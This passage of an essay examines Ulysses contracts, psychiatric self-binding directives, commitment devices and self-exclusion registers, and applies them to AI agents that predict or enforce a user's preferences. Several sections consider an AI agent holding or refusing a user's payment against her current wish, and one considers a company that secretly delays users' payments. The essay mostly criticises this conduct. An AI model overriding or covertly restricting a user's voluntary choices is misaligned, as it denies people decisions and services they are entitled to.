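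Language models that have only demographic facts about a person tend to give those facts too much weight, so an agent that relied on their predictions would be stereotyping its user. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' predictions with real answers from American and international surveys. Among real Americans, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the models' predictions it explained up to about 67%. None of the models predicted individuals' answers better than the strongest simple statistical baseline.

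Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, makes the deeper objection that autonomy involves more than having one's preferences satisfied. This seems right. A perfect prediction can give a person the result she would have chosen, but she still hasn't chosen it. In Enoch's terms, it can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. For a patient who will never wake up, nonalienation, or living and dying by her own commitments, may be the only part of autonomy that others can still protect. A prediction based partly on other people is better than ignoring her wishes.

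Weissglass and colleagues suggest using the predictions to help decide what is in a patient's best interests. Doctors who do this don't have to pretend that the patient consented. Overruling a competent user on the same grounds would be hard paternalism.

### When the person can answer

If a patient is unconscious, the alternative to a predictor is somebody else's guess. A predictor that is often wrong may still be worth using if it is wrong less often than her relatives. Earp and colleagues argue for comparing methods this way because nobody can check a prediction with the patient herself. She may die, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. They propose testing predictors on competent people in imagined scenarios and, where possible, on people who later turn out to have been close to losing capacity.

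Relatives may accept help from a tool that predicts a patient's preferences but not want it to replace them. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but surrogates wanted to decide how to use the predictions. Some worried that hospitals might use them to deny expensive care.

A user who is awake can answer for herself, and in the studies of real people, researchers checked each prediction against what the person said. If a digital twin predicts that the user would agree to wait and she says no, the natural conclusion is that the twin was wrong.

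Park and colleagues' participants changed about one answer in five within two weeks. Some of those were probably real changes of mind, and people don't lose the right to decide tonight because they might decide differently in two weeks. A developer might argue that such unreliability means a user's "no" tonight may be a slip, and that the twin may be closer to what she generally thinks. If the agent suspects a slip, it can ask her once more, but a prediction of her usual preferences can't show that her "no" isn't voluntary enough.

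Predictions are more useful for working out what to ask her, and when. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that a predictor could draft a patient's advance directive, a document that sets out her wishes for future treatment, so that she could correct it while she is still well. Similarly, a bank agent might infer from the user's past regrets that she would like it to hold large payments after midnight, and show her that rule during the day, when she is calm. If she rejects it, she corrects the agent's mistake before it does her any harm. If she approves it, the agent can rely on her actual consent, given in advance, instead of a prediction.

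## Ulysses contracts: letting an earlier decision bind a later one

Suppose that on a calm afternoon a user approves a rule that her bank's AI agent should hold large payments after midnight. At 2 a.m. she remembers the rule and tells the agent to ignore it. She has now given two real instructions that conflict, and the agent has to decide which to follow.

A Ulysses contract is meant for this situation, because it authorizes others to override a wish a person expects to have later. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey* (Ulysses is the Latin name for Odysseus), but the practice was also familiar in ancient Rome. Seneca mentions people who tell their servants to take them away from a party if they get drunk, and others who order that nobody obey them when they are ill.

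### Agreement, change of will, enforcement

Circe warns Odysseus that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive. He has his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast, and he orders them not to release him until they are out of danger, even if he commands it. A Ulysses contract therefore has three stages:

1. A person tells others when and how they should override her.
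2. The wish she predicted arrives, and she wants to act on it.
3. The others hold her to the agreement while she protests.

In his 1972 article, Gerald Dworkin thinks the sailors are fairly well justified in refusing to untie Odysseus. Even if he says he has changed his mind, they may ignore him, because he ordered them to keep him tied up to guard against just such a change.

The sailors don't have to work out what Odysseus would have agreed to, as they would under hypothetical consent, because he told them. The contract also differs from an ordinary advance directive, such as a living will. Doctors usually consult a living will when the patient can no longer say anything that might conflict with her earlier wishes, whereas Odysseus is awake and shouting to be released.

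Paternalism is interference without consent, so the sailors are acting paternalistically only if Ulysses's earlier consent no longer counts. If his protest has withdrawn it, they are overruling him for his own good. That is hard paternalism unless the song has made his new choice not voluntary enough.

### When two preferences conflict

People's wishes often change without any need for a Ulysses contract. The economist Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gives the example of someone deciding in summer whether to book a ski holiday, who tries to predict his winter preferences so that he can satisfy them. But someone who knows he will want to watch the late movie may ask for a hotel room without a television, to frustrate that later preference. Schelling says that such people behave as if two selves took turns being in command, though he doesn't insist that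 there really are two.

Schelling opens with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost his leg, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith approaches with a hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab understands what will happen if they leave the wound alone, but begs them not to burn him. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he began to doubt what the thanks would prove, because a grateful patient might take back his thanks if the other leg also had to be burned. Schelling also noticed that he was judging while in no pain. He concluded that he couldn't weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life, and that he was simply taking the side of the Ahab who wanted to live.

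Ahab hadn't agreed to anything in advance. Schelling's closer parallel to Odysseus is a patient allergic to anesthetics who signs a request, before witnesses, that her surgeons carry on however much she begs them to stop. Schelling expects them to comply, trusting that the self who signed will be back in charge once the pain is over. The surgeons have her prior consent, which Ahab's sailors lacked, but she gave it before she knew how bad the pain would be.

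As Schelling described it, American law gave people little help in binding themselves. A guest could not authorize a weight-loss resort to keep him there after he asked to leave. The person who receives a promise can release the promiser, so someone who makes a promise to himself can release himself whenever he likes. Schelling asked whether he could have his bank refuse his checks unless he passed a test showing that he was his authentic self, and answered "not easily."

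Schelling saw a gap in the law here but was wary of filling it, because the wrong self might act first and bind the other, and because an employer or a judge might pressure people into "voluntary" restrictions. He mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation if she agreed to be sterilized.

### Three difficult agreements

Schelling also worried about people who change their minds for good reasons. He imagines that he has agreed to pay a penalty whenever anyone catches him smoking, and then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. He is thinking clearly, but under the agreement he would still have to pay the penalty if caught.

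Derek Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian, whom Feinberg discusses in *Harm to Self*, has no such new information. He is a young socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Feinberg calls him Boris and supposes that he later becomes conservative and begs his wife to let him keep the land.

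The most extreme agreement is a contract to become someone's slave, which Mill thought the law was right not to enforce. He argued that others normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that such a man be "free not to be free."

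Any account of why an earlier decision should prevail has to deal with these three people as well as with Odysseus.

### A clearer mind or a deeper self

One possible reason to let the earlier decision bind is that the person was thinking better when she made it. In one of Feinberg's examples, a man asks a friend to wake him at five and to ignore whatever he mumbles. In another, a guest with a drinking problem asks his host to pour him only two drinks next week. Both men's later requests will be much less voluntary than their earlier ones.

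However, this reason supports the more voluntary decision, which isn't always the earlier one. Someone in a brief, deep depression might make a friend promise to do something and insist that the promise is irrevocable. If he recovers and wants to release the friend from it, Feinberg thinks the friend should listen to him. The reason also doesn't support holding the smoker or Boris to their agreements, since both may be thinking as clearly as they ever did. The slave who wants to leave may be thinking more clearly than when he signed.

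Another possible reason to let the earlier decision bind is that it expresses deeper commitments. The social theorist Jon Elster, whose book *Ulysses and the Sirens* Schelling drew on, proposed a way to recognize the authentic self. According to Schelling, Elster observed that one self typically plans ahead and restricts the other's options, while the other is absorbed in the present. Odysseus made arrangements before he reached the Sirens, but under their spell he only wanted to get loose.

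Planning is some evidence of what a person cares about, but people can also plan for bad aims. Schelling points out that Mr. Hyde might arrange for Dr. Jekyll to keep a supply of the drink that turns him into Hyde. Boris's case is harder still for this view, because his conservatism may run as deep at fifty as his socialism did at twenty-five. Appealing to deep commitments could also justify enforcing a slavery contract. Feinberg imagines a benevolent man who sells himself for ten million dollars and gives the money to medical research. The cause may be his deepest commitment, but few people would send the police to bring him back if he ran away.

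### A change she saw coming

Dworkin's defense of the sailors relies instead on the fact that Odysseus foresaw his later wish. Feinberg says something similar about Boris. The young man made the arrangement because he feared becoming conservative, so the older man can hardly cite his conservatism as a reason to cancel it.

Foresight matters because it shows that the agreement covers what has happened, but it doesn't show that the later wish is mistaken. A woman of twenty may correctly predict that she will want children at thirty-five, and may dislike the idea, but her prediction doesn't discredit the wish when it comes. Similarly, someone who agreed to become a slave probably foresaw wanting to escape, and that doesn't discredit his wish to escape.

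It also matters exactly what the person foresaw. Schelling's smoker expected to want a cigarette because of a craving that would make him forget his health. He didn't expect to become so ill that he had no health left to protect. If his friends enforce the penalty because he foresaw "wanting to smoke", they follow his words but ignore the reason he gave. They could reasonably treat his illness as something the agreement never covered. Boris can't claim that his agreement didn't cover his situation, because he has changed in just the way he feared.

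### Consent that stays in force

Feinberg's more ambitious reason is that the earlier consent still counts as consent. If a man signs a living will at forty and at seventy falls into the condition it describes, doctors don't need to guess what he would say now, provided he could have withdrawn his consent at any time in between.

A Ulysses contract is harder to fit into this account, because it is meant to stop a person from withdrawing her consent at the crucial time. Feinberg replies that the earlier and later selves are one person, and that her authority over her life extends over time. If she may not give up some later freedom for something she wants now, she has less authority over her life. So when the two decisions are equally voluntary, and she clearly gave up the right to revoke the first, he thinks the first should prevail.

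The legal scholar Donald Regan suggested that a person who has changed enough is, for moral purposes, someone else. His example is a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet until an accident makes her cautious. If she is then a different person, making the younger rider wear a helmet protects someone other than that rider. Feinberg answers that she keeps her name, her marriage and her debts, and is the same woman with a changed attitude to helmets. Even a murderer who reforms completely must be the man who committed the crime, or he would have nothing to repent.

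Feinberg therefore thinks Boris's wife has a duty to refuse him. But he adds that she might be right to break her promise out of pity if keeping it would make Boris permanently and severely miserable. Feinberg wants her to admit that she would then be breaking an obligation, though for a weightier reason.

Boris's case is a poor model for protecting people from themselves, because she is keeping the land for the peasants, whereas the sailors restrain Ulysses for his own good. Her refusal therefore isn't paternalistic, even if Boris's consent has lapsed. The peasants' interest and her own promise are both reasons to refuse him. If the young Boris had instead arranged to stay poor because he thought poverty would be good for his character, it would be much harder to justify holding the older man to that arrangement.

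Slavery is the hardest case for Feinberg's theory. He accepts that a competent adult could, in principle, voluntarily give up his freedom for life, so he explains the law's refusal to enforce such a contract on other grounds. Tests of voluntariness are fallible, and a mistake could leave a mentally ill person enslaved. Enforcement would also mean hunting down escapees and returning them in irons, which would harm the public. These are good reasons for a legislature, but they make the wrong done to the slave depend too much on how reliable the tests are and how unpleasant enforcement is. Making him return would seem wrong even if everyone knew he had signed voluntarily and a written request were enough to bring him back.

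Dworkin takes Mill to be protecting the future choices of a man who would sell himself into slavery, and accepts this as a narrow justification for paternalism. Feinberg objects that a rule of preserving as much freedom as possible would also justify interfering with smoking and eating fried food, since both shorten lives and so reduce the total freedom people enjoy.

A passage that Dworkin quotes from Mill's writing on economics suggests a better way to limit such contracts. Mill thought people's judgment of their own interests deserves deference when it rests on experience, especially present experience. It deserves much less when they make a decision about the distant future that they can't reverse "even after experience has condemned it." Odysseus is tied up only until the ship has passed the island, while the slave is bound for life. If a person can reconsider her contract after each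 time it takes effect, she can learn from having lived under it. Her earlier consent then has a much better claim to be continuing consent, because she has repeated chances to end it.

### Which Ulysses to believe

Even when a contract is valid, the people who enforce it have to work out whether to trust the person's earlier or later decision. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc poses this problem to graduate students by asking how the shipmates in the *Odyssey* know which Ulysses to trust.

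Homer's sailors can see the Sirens' island, so they know when their captain's order applies and when it ends. The wax in their ears keeps them from hearing either the Sirens or his arguments. Most enforcers of a Ulysses contract have a harder task, because they must judge whether it applies from what the person says and does.

What a person says may not help much in judging whether she is competent to decide. In *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, Standing and Lawlor (2019) imagine how Ulysses might do on a test of his competence. He could explain that everyone who tried to reach the Sirens has died, but that this proves only that the attempt is very risky, and that he can't think of a better death than trying. He understands the facts, reasons about them and states a decision, so he might well pass.

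Standing and Lawlor suggest looking at how the person changed her mind. In one of their examples, Jack makes an appointment and tells his doctors that he wants to cancel his contract. In another, the police have arrested him, a friend reports that he has stopped taking his medication, and he announces that he no longer needs it. They borrow a test from the bioethicist Ryan Spellecy, who asks whether the person has rationally reconsidered her plan or merely has a strong new desire. Like Feinberg's tribunal, doctors who use this test don't have to decide whether her new choice is wise.

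The test will still miss some genuine changes of mind. A patient may not think about her contract until doctors start to enforce it. Or she may change her mind because enforcement has taught her what a locked ward is like. That is a good reason, and she couldn't have raised it at an appointment beforehand.

In some cases no test can show which of a person's conflicting selves is the real one. Schelling describes a patient who begs every night for an end to an unbearable life and is relieved every midday that nobody listened. The night self may be overreacting to the dark, or the day self may be forgetting how bad the pain was. Schelling thinks both may be authentic. If they are, choosing between them is a question of fairness, which the enforcer can't avoid by trying to work out which is the real patient.

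### Psychiatric directives

Psychiatry has developed Ulysses contracts further than any other field, usually under the name "self-binding directives." *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) defines them as psychiatric advance directives in which people consent to involuntary admission and treatment during a future crisis.

Standing and Lawlor retell Spellecy's story of Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia. Medication keeps her well with few side effects, but after a long time without a relapse she decides she no longer needs it and stops taking it. She becomes distrustful, then paranoid, and begins to hear voices. She disappears and lives on the streets until the police arrest her and take her to an emergency room. She recovers, goes back to work, and later stops taking her medication again.

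The best time to step in is between her good health and the full relapse, a period that Standing and Lawlor call spiralling. Treatment could still prevent the relapse then, but many patients at this stage can pass a test of competence and so have the right to refuse it. Standing and Lawlor argue that doctors should follow the contract anyway, unless there is enough evidence that the patient has genuinely changed her mind. They give four arguments, which they want readers to take together:

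1. Competence comes in degrees. A spiralling patient may pass the usual test and still be less competent than when she wrote the contract. Doctors could compare the two levels, or demand a higher level than usual before she can set the contract aside.
2. The contract protects what matters most to her, such as her work, her reputation and the people she loves.
3. The restriction is temporary, and she can change or cancel the contract once she is well. Standing and Lawlor therefore call it soft paternalism, and compare her to the man on the unsafe bridge.
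4. Failing to act can be as bad as doing harm. A father who lets his baby starve is no better than one who smothers it. Likewise, doctors who have a duty of care and ignore a vulnerable patient's contract may be neglecting her.

The claim about soft paternalism is the least secure, because an intervention can be temporary without being soft. If doctors hold Lucy for an afternoon to learn whether she is spiralling, they are treating her like the man on the bridge. If they then medicate her for three weeks, they are no longer finding anything out. Those weeks are soft paternalism only if her refusal wasn't voluntary enough, so the third argument depends on the first. Otherwise, only her earlier consent can keep the treatment from being hard paternalism.

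The first argument is stronger if the higher standard reflects the danger of a relapse, as Feinberg's would. Standing and Lawlor also suggest that the contract itself could be a reason to raise the standard. That comes close to assuming that the earlier decision has authority, which is what they set out to show. But the contract does give doctors evidence they would otherwise lack. If Lucy wrote that she always says she is cured shortly before she disappears, doctors have good reason to worry when she says it.

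Standing and Lawlor admit that the fourth argument, taken alone, leads only to a stalemate. It shows that doing nothing isn't automatically the safe choice, but they rely on the other arguments to show that treating her is better.

They also propose safeguards. The patient must start the process herself while she is well, must have relapsed before, and may commit herself only to treatments that have worked for her. The contract should describe the signs of her relapse, name who may intervene, and set a time limit. It could also state how much physical restraint she will accept, so that doctors must stop if enforcing the contract would take more. These rules address much of Mill's worry, because the patient decides from experience and can reverse her decision.

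These arguments may not apply to other conditions. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, discuss patients who ask for compulsory care because they can't trust their suicidal impulses. They conclude that such care isn't justified when its benefit is seriously uncertain. Lucy's medication has worked every time, which gives her doctors much better grounds for using force.

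### Permission to treat and a duty to treat

Even a valid Ulysses contract may not be reason enough to act on it. In *Ulysses revisited* (*Ethik in der Medizin*, 2024), Hallich distinguishes whether compulsory treatment is justified from whether it is right. A contract authorizes doctors to treat the patient and protects them from blame, but in Hallich's view, whether the treatment was right depends on whether she consents to it afterwards. If she never does, treating her was justified but wrong. If doctors ignore the contract and she is later glad they left her alone, they were right to ignore it. Hallich concludes that such contracts should be neither morally nor legally binding.

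The appeal to later consent has the weaknesses of future-oriented consent, but Hallich's conclusion doesn't depend on it. As Feinberg explains in *Harm to Self*, a promise obligates the person who makes it, while consent gives someone else permission. By signing, Lucy permits her doctors to treat her. They have a duty to treat her only if they promised to or their duty of care requires it.

Permission leaves her doctors room for judgment. If the only free bed is on a ward where she was once assaulted, and she didn't think of this when she wrote the contract, they may reasonably decide not to use the power she gave them. But she wrote the contract because she knew she would object, so it is useless to her if they set it aside whenever she does.

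### What patients want, and what Dutch law allows

The largest body of evidence on what patients think comes from an online survey in Britain. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, report on 932 people who said that a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% thought self-binding statements a good idea, 13% were ambivalent and 10% were against them. The researchers then analyzed the reasons that 565 of them gave:

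| | In favor (463) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that their thinking is distorted when unwell | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Said that their thinking is valid when unwell | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Saw harms in principle, such as loss of power | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Had concerns about drafting or carrying out the statement | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Had been detained for treatment | 36% | 32% | 25% |

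Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained, so unfamiliarity with compulsory treatment doesn't explain their support. One supporter wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

Only 5.6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey or a parallel questionnaire for carers, and those who gave reasons were mostly white British women. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement. The question was whether others should respect a care plan that the person no longer agrees with during an episode of illness. It didn't mention force or specify whether the person could still pass a test of competence. Philosophers argue most about the case where the person could.

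People who approve of the idea also may not sign a document. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, cites two surveys of people with bipolar disorder in which only about 11% and 17% had made formal advance requests for treatment, and about 10% and 6% had made formal refusals. These were ordinary advance statements without a self-binding clause.

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008 and updated it in 2020. When the government was still considering the idea, *Ulysses Arrangements* (Gremmen, Beekman and colleagues, 2002) explained that it would allow compulsory admission or treatment on less strict grounds than the law then required, with the patient's earlier choice as the justification. *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry*, a Dutch article, explains that doctors could admit someone who refused, even if she didn't meet the legal test of being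 dangerous.

Under Dutch law, consenting in advance to compulsory treatment makes it easier to impose, but refusing it in advance may not prevent it. People have been able to make binding refusals of treatment since 1995. However, *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that doctors can override a psychiatric patient's refusal if she meets the criteria for compulsory care, which include a risk of serious harm to herself or others. Danger to others could explain part of the difference. But if the reason for honoring advance consent is respect for the patient's earlier decision, the same reason applies to a refusal that affects only her.

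There is little evidence about how the Dutch directives work in practice. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that, fifteen years after the law began, there were still few data on the views of the people involved. It presents interviews with patients and professionals with experience of enforceable directives. Standing and Lawlor cite earlier interviews by Gremmen and others, in which writing a contract increased people's confidence about coping with a future crisis. That benefit comes from planning, and a person might get much of it from a plan that nobody enforces against her will.

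### Last month's instruction

In the advance-refusal version of the transfer case, the user told her agent last month to refuse requests like tonight's. That instruction was a Ulysses contract only if she also said that the refusal should hold even if she later objected. People replace their instructions all the time, and if she said only "don't make risky investments for me", her new instruction to send the $40,000 cancels the old one.

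If she did, the agent is justified in enforcing it when these conditions hold:

1. She made the agreement voluntarily and understood how the agent would enforce it.
2. Tonight's wish is the one she foresaw, and she has it for the kind of reason she foresaw.
3. Something other than the wish itself and her protest shows that the agreement applies.
4. She has been free to cancel it outside the situation it covers, and will be again.
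5. The agent does no more than she authorized, and stops when she said it should.
6. The agent has no good reason to think that enforcement would defeat her purpose.

Suppose she wrote: "I have twice lost money on things I bought at night. After midnight, hold any investment over $5,000 until noon, whatever I say." The agent can then hold the transfer even if she is calm, because it needs to know only the time and the amount, not her state of mind. She could have cancelled the rule on any afternoon, and she can send the money at noon. Some would call the hold a mild case of hard paternalism, because her protest tonight withdraws her consent. But she chose from her own experience when she would be able to withdraw it, and she has to wait only ten hours.

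Small changes to the case would change the answer. If the money is a deposit on a house and the seller's deadline is 8 a.m., she isn't making the kind of purchase she was worried about. She might invent such a story, but the agent can ask to see the contract instead of judging whether she is sincere. If she wrote "never let me invest again", the agent should let her cancel that during the day, or she will have bound herself for life because of one bad month. Since she authorized only a hold, the agent may not message her sister or move her savings.

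If any of the conditions fails, the contract gives the agent no additional authority over her. If her choice is voluntary enough and the agent blocks it for her own good, that is hard paternalism, even if the agent quotes what she said last month.

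## Commitment devices in practice, and AI systems that enforce them

A rule that holds a user's payments after midnight can bind her fairly only if she understood the rule when she agreed to it. Economists have tested how well people choose such rules by offering them real commitment devices, which are ways for people to restrict or penalize their own later options. A Ulysses contract is a commitment device in which somebody else does the restraining. Most of the devices in these trials are simpler, such as a savings account that stays locked until Christmas.

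### Locked savings

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports the best-known trial, in which a rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen current and former clients an account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so its only added feature was the restriction on withdrawals, yet 202 people (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among those offered the account than in the control group, though the difference was only about $8 a person. The first group's average includes people who declined the account, so the result can't be due simply to keen savers signing up.

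The bank would open the lock early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client brought a hospital bill, a death certificate or a paper from a local official. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months, but they gave a client whose life had changed a way out, and they let the bank's staff check a document instead of judging her sincerity.

The average includes many failures. John (2018) points out in *When Commitment Fails* that half of these clients deposited nothing after opening the account. Of the 62 who had chosen a target amount, only six reached it within a year.

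In John's own trial, another Philippine bank offered a stricter account to half of 913 people. The account required a fixed deposit every week or two, and clients who stopped depositing paid a penalty they had set. By people's target dates, the offer had raised average savings by 429 pesos (about $10), compared with 148 pesos for an offer of a locked account like the earlier one. But 55% of those who opened the stricter account defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. John doubts that bad luck explains the defaults, because unexpected bills would have interrupted people at every stage, whereas most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan.

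John also collected results from other trials:

| Commitment | Accepted the offer | Kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| Savings account with fixed deposits (John) | 27% | 45% |
| Smokers' savings, lost if they fail a nicotine test after six months | 11% | 34% |
| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% |
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | about 14% | 34% went at least once |

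The smokers' contract raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points among everyone offered it, but two thirds of the smokers who signed it didn't pass the test and lost their savings. John notes that people who fail may still benefit from having tried.

### Contracts chosen by mistake

People may also sign a contract without wanting what it does. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so the only good reason to take it is to put pressure on oneself. Almost half (49%) took it, compared with 64% when the target was eight visits and 32% when it was sixteen. People who got the 12-visit condition made about 3.5 more visits.

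The researchers then offered the same people the reverse, $80 only if they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, though few gym members can need help exercising less. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Checks ruled out the possibility that people had confused the two offers. Many seem to have misjudged what a conditional payment was worth, or to have liked the idea of a challenge. The researchers' model implies that the people who signed up to go more were worse off by an average of between $8 and $19.

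The same model helps explain why John's clients chose penalties that were too small. Economists use the term "present bias" for giving everything in the future less weight than the present. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the gym members gave later benefits only 55% of their full weight, but expected to give them 84%. Suppose a workout feels like a cost of $10 on the day and is worth $11 to a woman's later health. She wants to go when she plans ahead, and she expects the benefit to feel like $9.24 on the day (84% of $11), so she signs up for a $1 penalty for staying home. But when the day comes, the benefit feels like only $6.05 (55% of $11), and she would need a penalty of about $4 to go, so she stays home and pays the $1.

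A signature is therefore weaker evidence of informed consent than it seems. The gym study also tested a remedy. Some members saw their own past attendance and were told that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will come. These members were less likely to sign up to go more often. A developer who offered the midnight rule could similarly show the user last year's night payments and mark the ones the rule would have held. Some users would decide against the rule, and the signatures of the others would be stronger evidence of informed consent.

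### Why people seldom ask to be bound

Outside experiments, few people buy commitment for its own sake. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) lists only a few such products, including software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. Yet colleges set quizzes and ban laptops, and employers set deadlines and ask for progress reports. These rules make people do what they already intended to do, but no college advertises that it blocks classroom wifi. Laibson uses the term "commitment puzzle" for this combination of low demand for commitment products and widespread, unadvertised rules that serve the same purpose.

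A simple model shows the problem. Someone chooses an amount of effort, *e*, which costs *e*²/2 today and brings a reward of *e* tomorrow. With β as the weight she gives to the future, she chooses today's effort to maximize

β*e* − *e*²/2,

which gives *e* = β. When she plans for next week, both the cost and the reward lie in the future, so β reduces them equally and drops out of the choice. The best plan is then *e* = 1. If β is 0.55, she plans one unit of effort and does just over half of it.

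If she knew this about herself, she would want a deadline. But a naive person expects her future self to carry out the plan, so she sees no need for one. Laibson describes an experiment by Annastasia Fedyk in which the participants' β was 0.82. They estimated other people's β at 0.87, which was nearly right, and their own at 1.03, which would mean they had no bias.

Laibson's solution is that people choose a college or an employer by its reputation and by how satisfied its present members are, rather than by predicting how they would behave under its rules. A college that uses quizzes to make its students work produces successful graduates, and their success attracts applicants who would never have asked for quizzes. When customers do try to predict their own behavior and get it wrong, a company may do better by exploiting the mistake. Laibson cites evidence that gyms and credit card companies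 do this.

An AI company could follow the colleges' example by quietly slowing its users down and relying on good reviews to attract more of them. Laibson would class that as private paternalism, which includes any restriction a private institution imposes for people's own good, whether or not they agreed to it. A student who enrolls knowing the attendance rule has at least accepted it, but a user who gives a good review to an agent that secretly delays her payments has only approved afterward, which isn't the same as consenting.

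### Gamblers and gun buyers who exclude themselves

Many people ask to be bound once a habit has hurt them. In July 2026, 614,738 people were on the register run by Gamstop (2026), which bars them from Britain's licensed gambling websites, and more than half had chosen the five-year maximum. Registrations usually fell while England were playing in that summer's World Cup and rose afterwards, often on the next working day. ACMA's *BetStop* (2026) reports that 59,830 people had joined Australia's national register by the end of March 2026, and that 22,583 of them were no longer on it. The second figure includes both people who finished their chosen period and people who cancelled early, so it isn't a failure rate.

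The blog post *Voluntary Paternalism* (sidkol1, 2026) proposes extending such schemes to other dangerous activities. People would choose well in advance which prohibitions applied to them, and could lift one only after a long delay. This would improve on an ordinary ban if most people harmed by the activity opted in and most who benefit from it stayed out. The gym contracts sorted people badly in this way, but gambling registers do much better. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year, 9% of whom had used the national register. Of those who had used it, 80% showed signs of moderate-risk or problem gambling, compared with 21% of the rest.

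Almost half of the Swedes who had excluded themselves (49%) said that they had gambled anyway during the exclusion, compared with 38% in a 2020 survey of more frequent gamblers. They most often used online casinos, and the register doesn't cover foreign ones. The survey probably overstates how often exclusion fails, because it left out anyone who had stopped gambling for a whole year and counted some gambling that the register doesn't cover, such as lottery tickets from a grocery store. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025) reports on a narrower British evaluation, which found that about 8% of Gamstop's users had bet with unlicensed operators, some of which advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos".

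Evidence that self-exclusion reduces harm is encouraging but weak. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* cites a study in which people had fewer symptoms of problem gambling six months after excluding themselves. The improvement was smaller among the fifth who had tried to get around the exclusion. But people tend to sign up when things are at their worst, and some would have improved without excluding themselves. In another study in the review, about a third of people gambled at a venue that was supposed to turn them away, and those who stayed away did so mainly because they feared embarrassment if staff caught them. An AI agent that declines a payment in private can't deter people this way.

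American "do not sell" lists let people bar themselves from buying a gun. The laws are named after Donna Nathan, who had bipolar disorder and killed herself in 2018 with a gun she had just bought, after three voluntary hospital stays that year. The Trace (2024) found that only 132 people in Washington, Utah and Virginia had signed up, and that 13 of them had later removed themselves. Washington at first required people to visit a courthouse to sign up. KUNC's *Colorado’s ‘do not sell’ firearms registry on pace to go live* (2026) reports that Washington's registrations rose by more than 50% after the state allowed them online, and that Colorado, the fifth state with such a law, expects to open an online list by the end of 2026.

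Too few people have joined the lists to tell yet whether they save lives. The article *Suicide prevention and mood disorders* argues for the lists partly from studies estimating that one life was saved for every ten times the authorities removed someone's guns. But those removals were involuntary, and they took away guns that people already had.

### What AI users can set in advance

The idea of using an intelligent machine to enforce a Ulysses contract is older than today's chatbots. Gransche (2019), in *A Ulysses pact with artificial systems*, imagined "Ulysses-pact technologies" that would hold people to their commitments by making it impossible to revise them in a weak moment. Gransche asked whether these would help people achieve what they wanted on their own terms or would be "a ruse, devised to drill predictable consumers".

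The products of 2026 don't bind users that firmly. Users of Anthropic's Claude can choose quiet hours for each day of the week. According to Anthropic, a user who opens Claude during those hours sees a reminder that she set the time aside, and can click "Continue" to proceed. She can also set break reminders, for example every 30 minutes, and can dismiss them all, according to Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard*. Most assistants also accept standing instructions in ordinary words, such as never to discuss calorie counts or to ask before every payment. This is the usual way to block a topic, but the user can normally unblock it with her next message.

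ChatGPT's trusted contact feature comes closer to a Ulysses contract because it involves someone else. An adult user names a person to be alerted if she seems to be at risk of suicide. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the contact must accept the role within a week, and a sample alert warns that the system may have misread the user. But the user chooses only who the contact is and can't write her own trigger, such as "tell my sister if I stop sleeping".

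OpenAI says in its announcement that she can also remove the contact at any time, which includes the middle of a crisis. The arrangement is therefore a standing permission that she can withdraw, not a binding commitment. That makes it easy to justify, but it doesn't protect her if she removes the contact on a night when she wants nobody to know she is in crisis.

There seems to be no published trial of an AI that keeps holding people to a commitment after they have asked it to stop. The best available evidence comes from banks and gambling registers, but they differ importantly from an AI agent in that they interpret almost nothing.

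### When the enforcer also interprets

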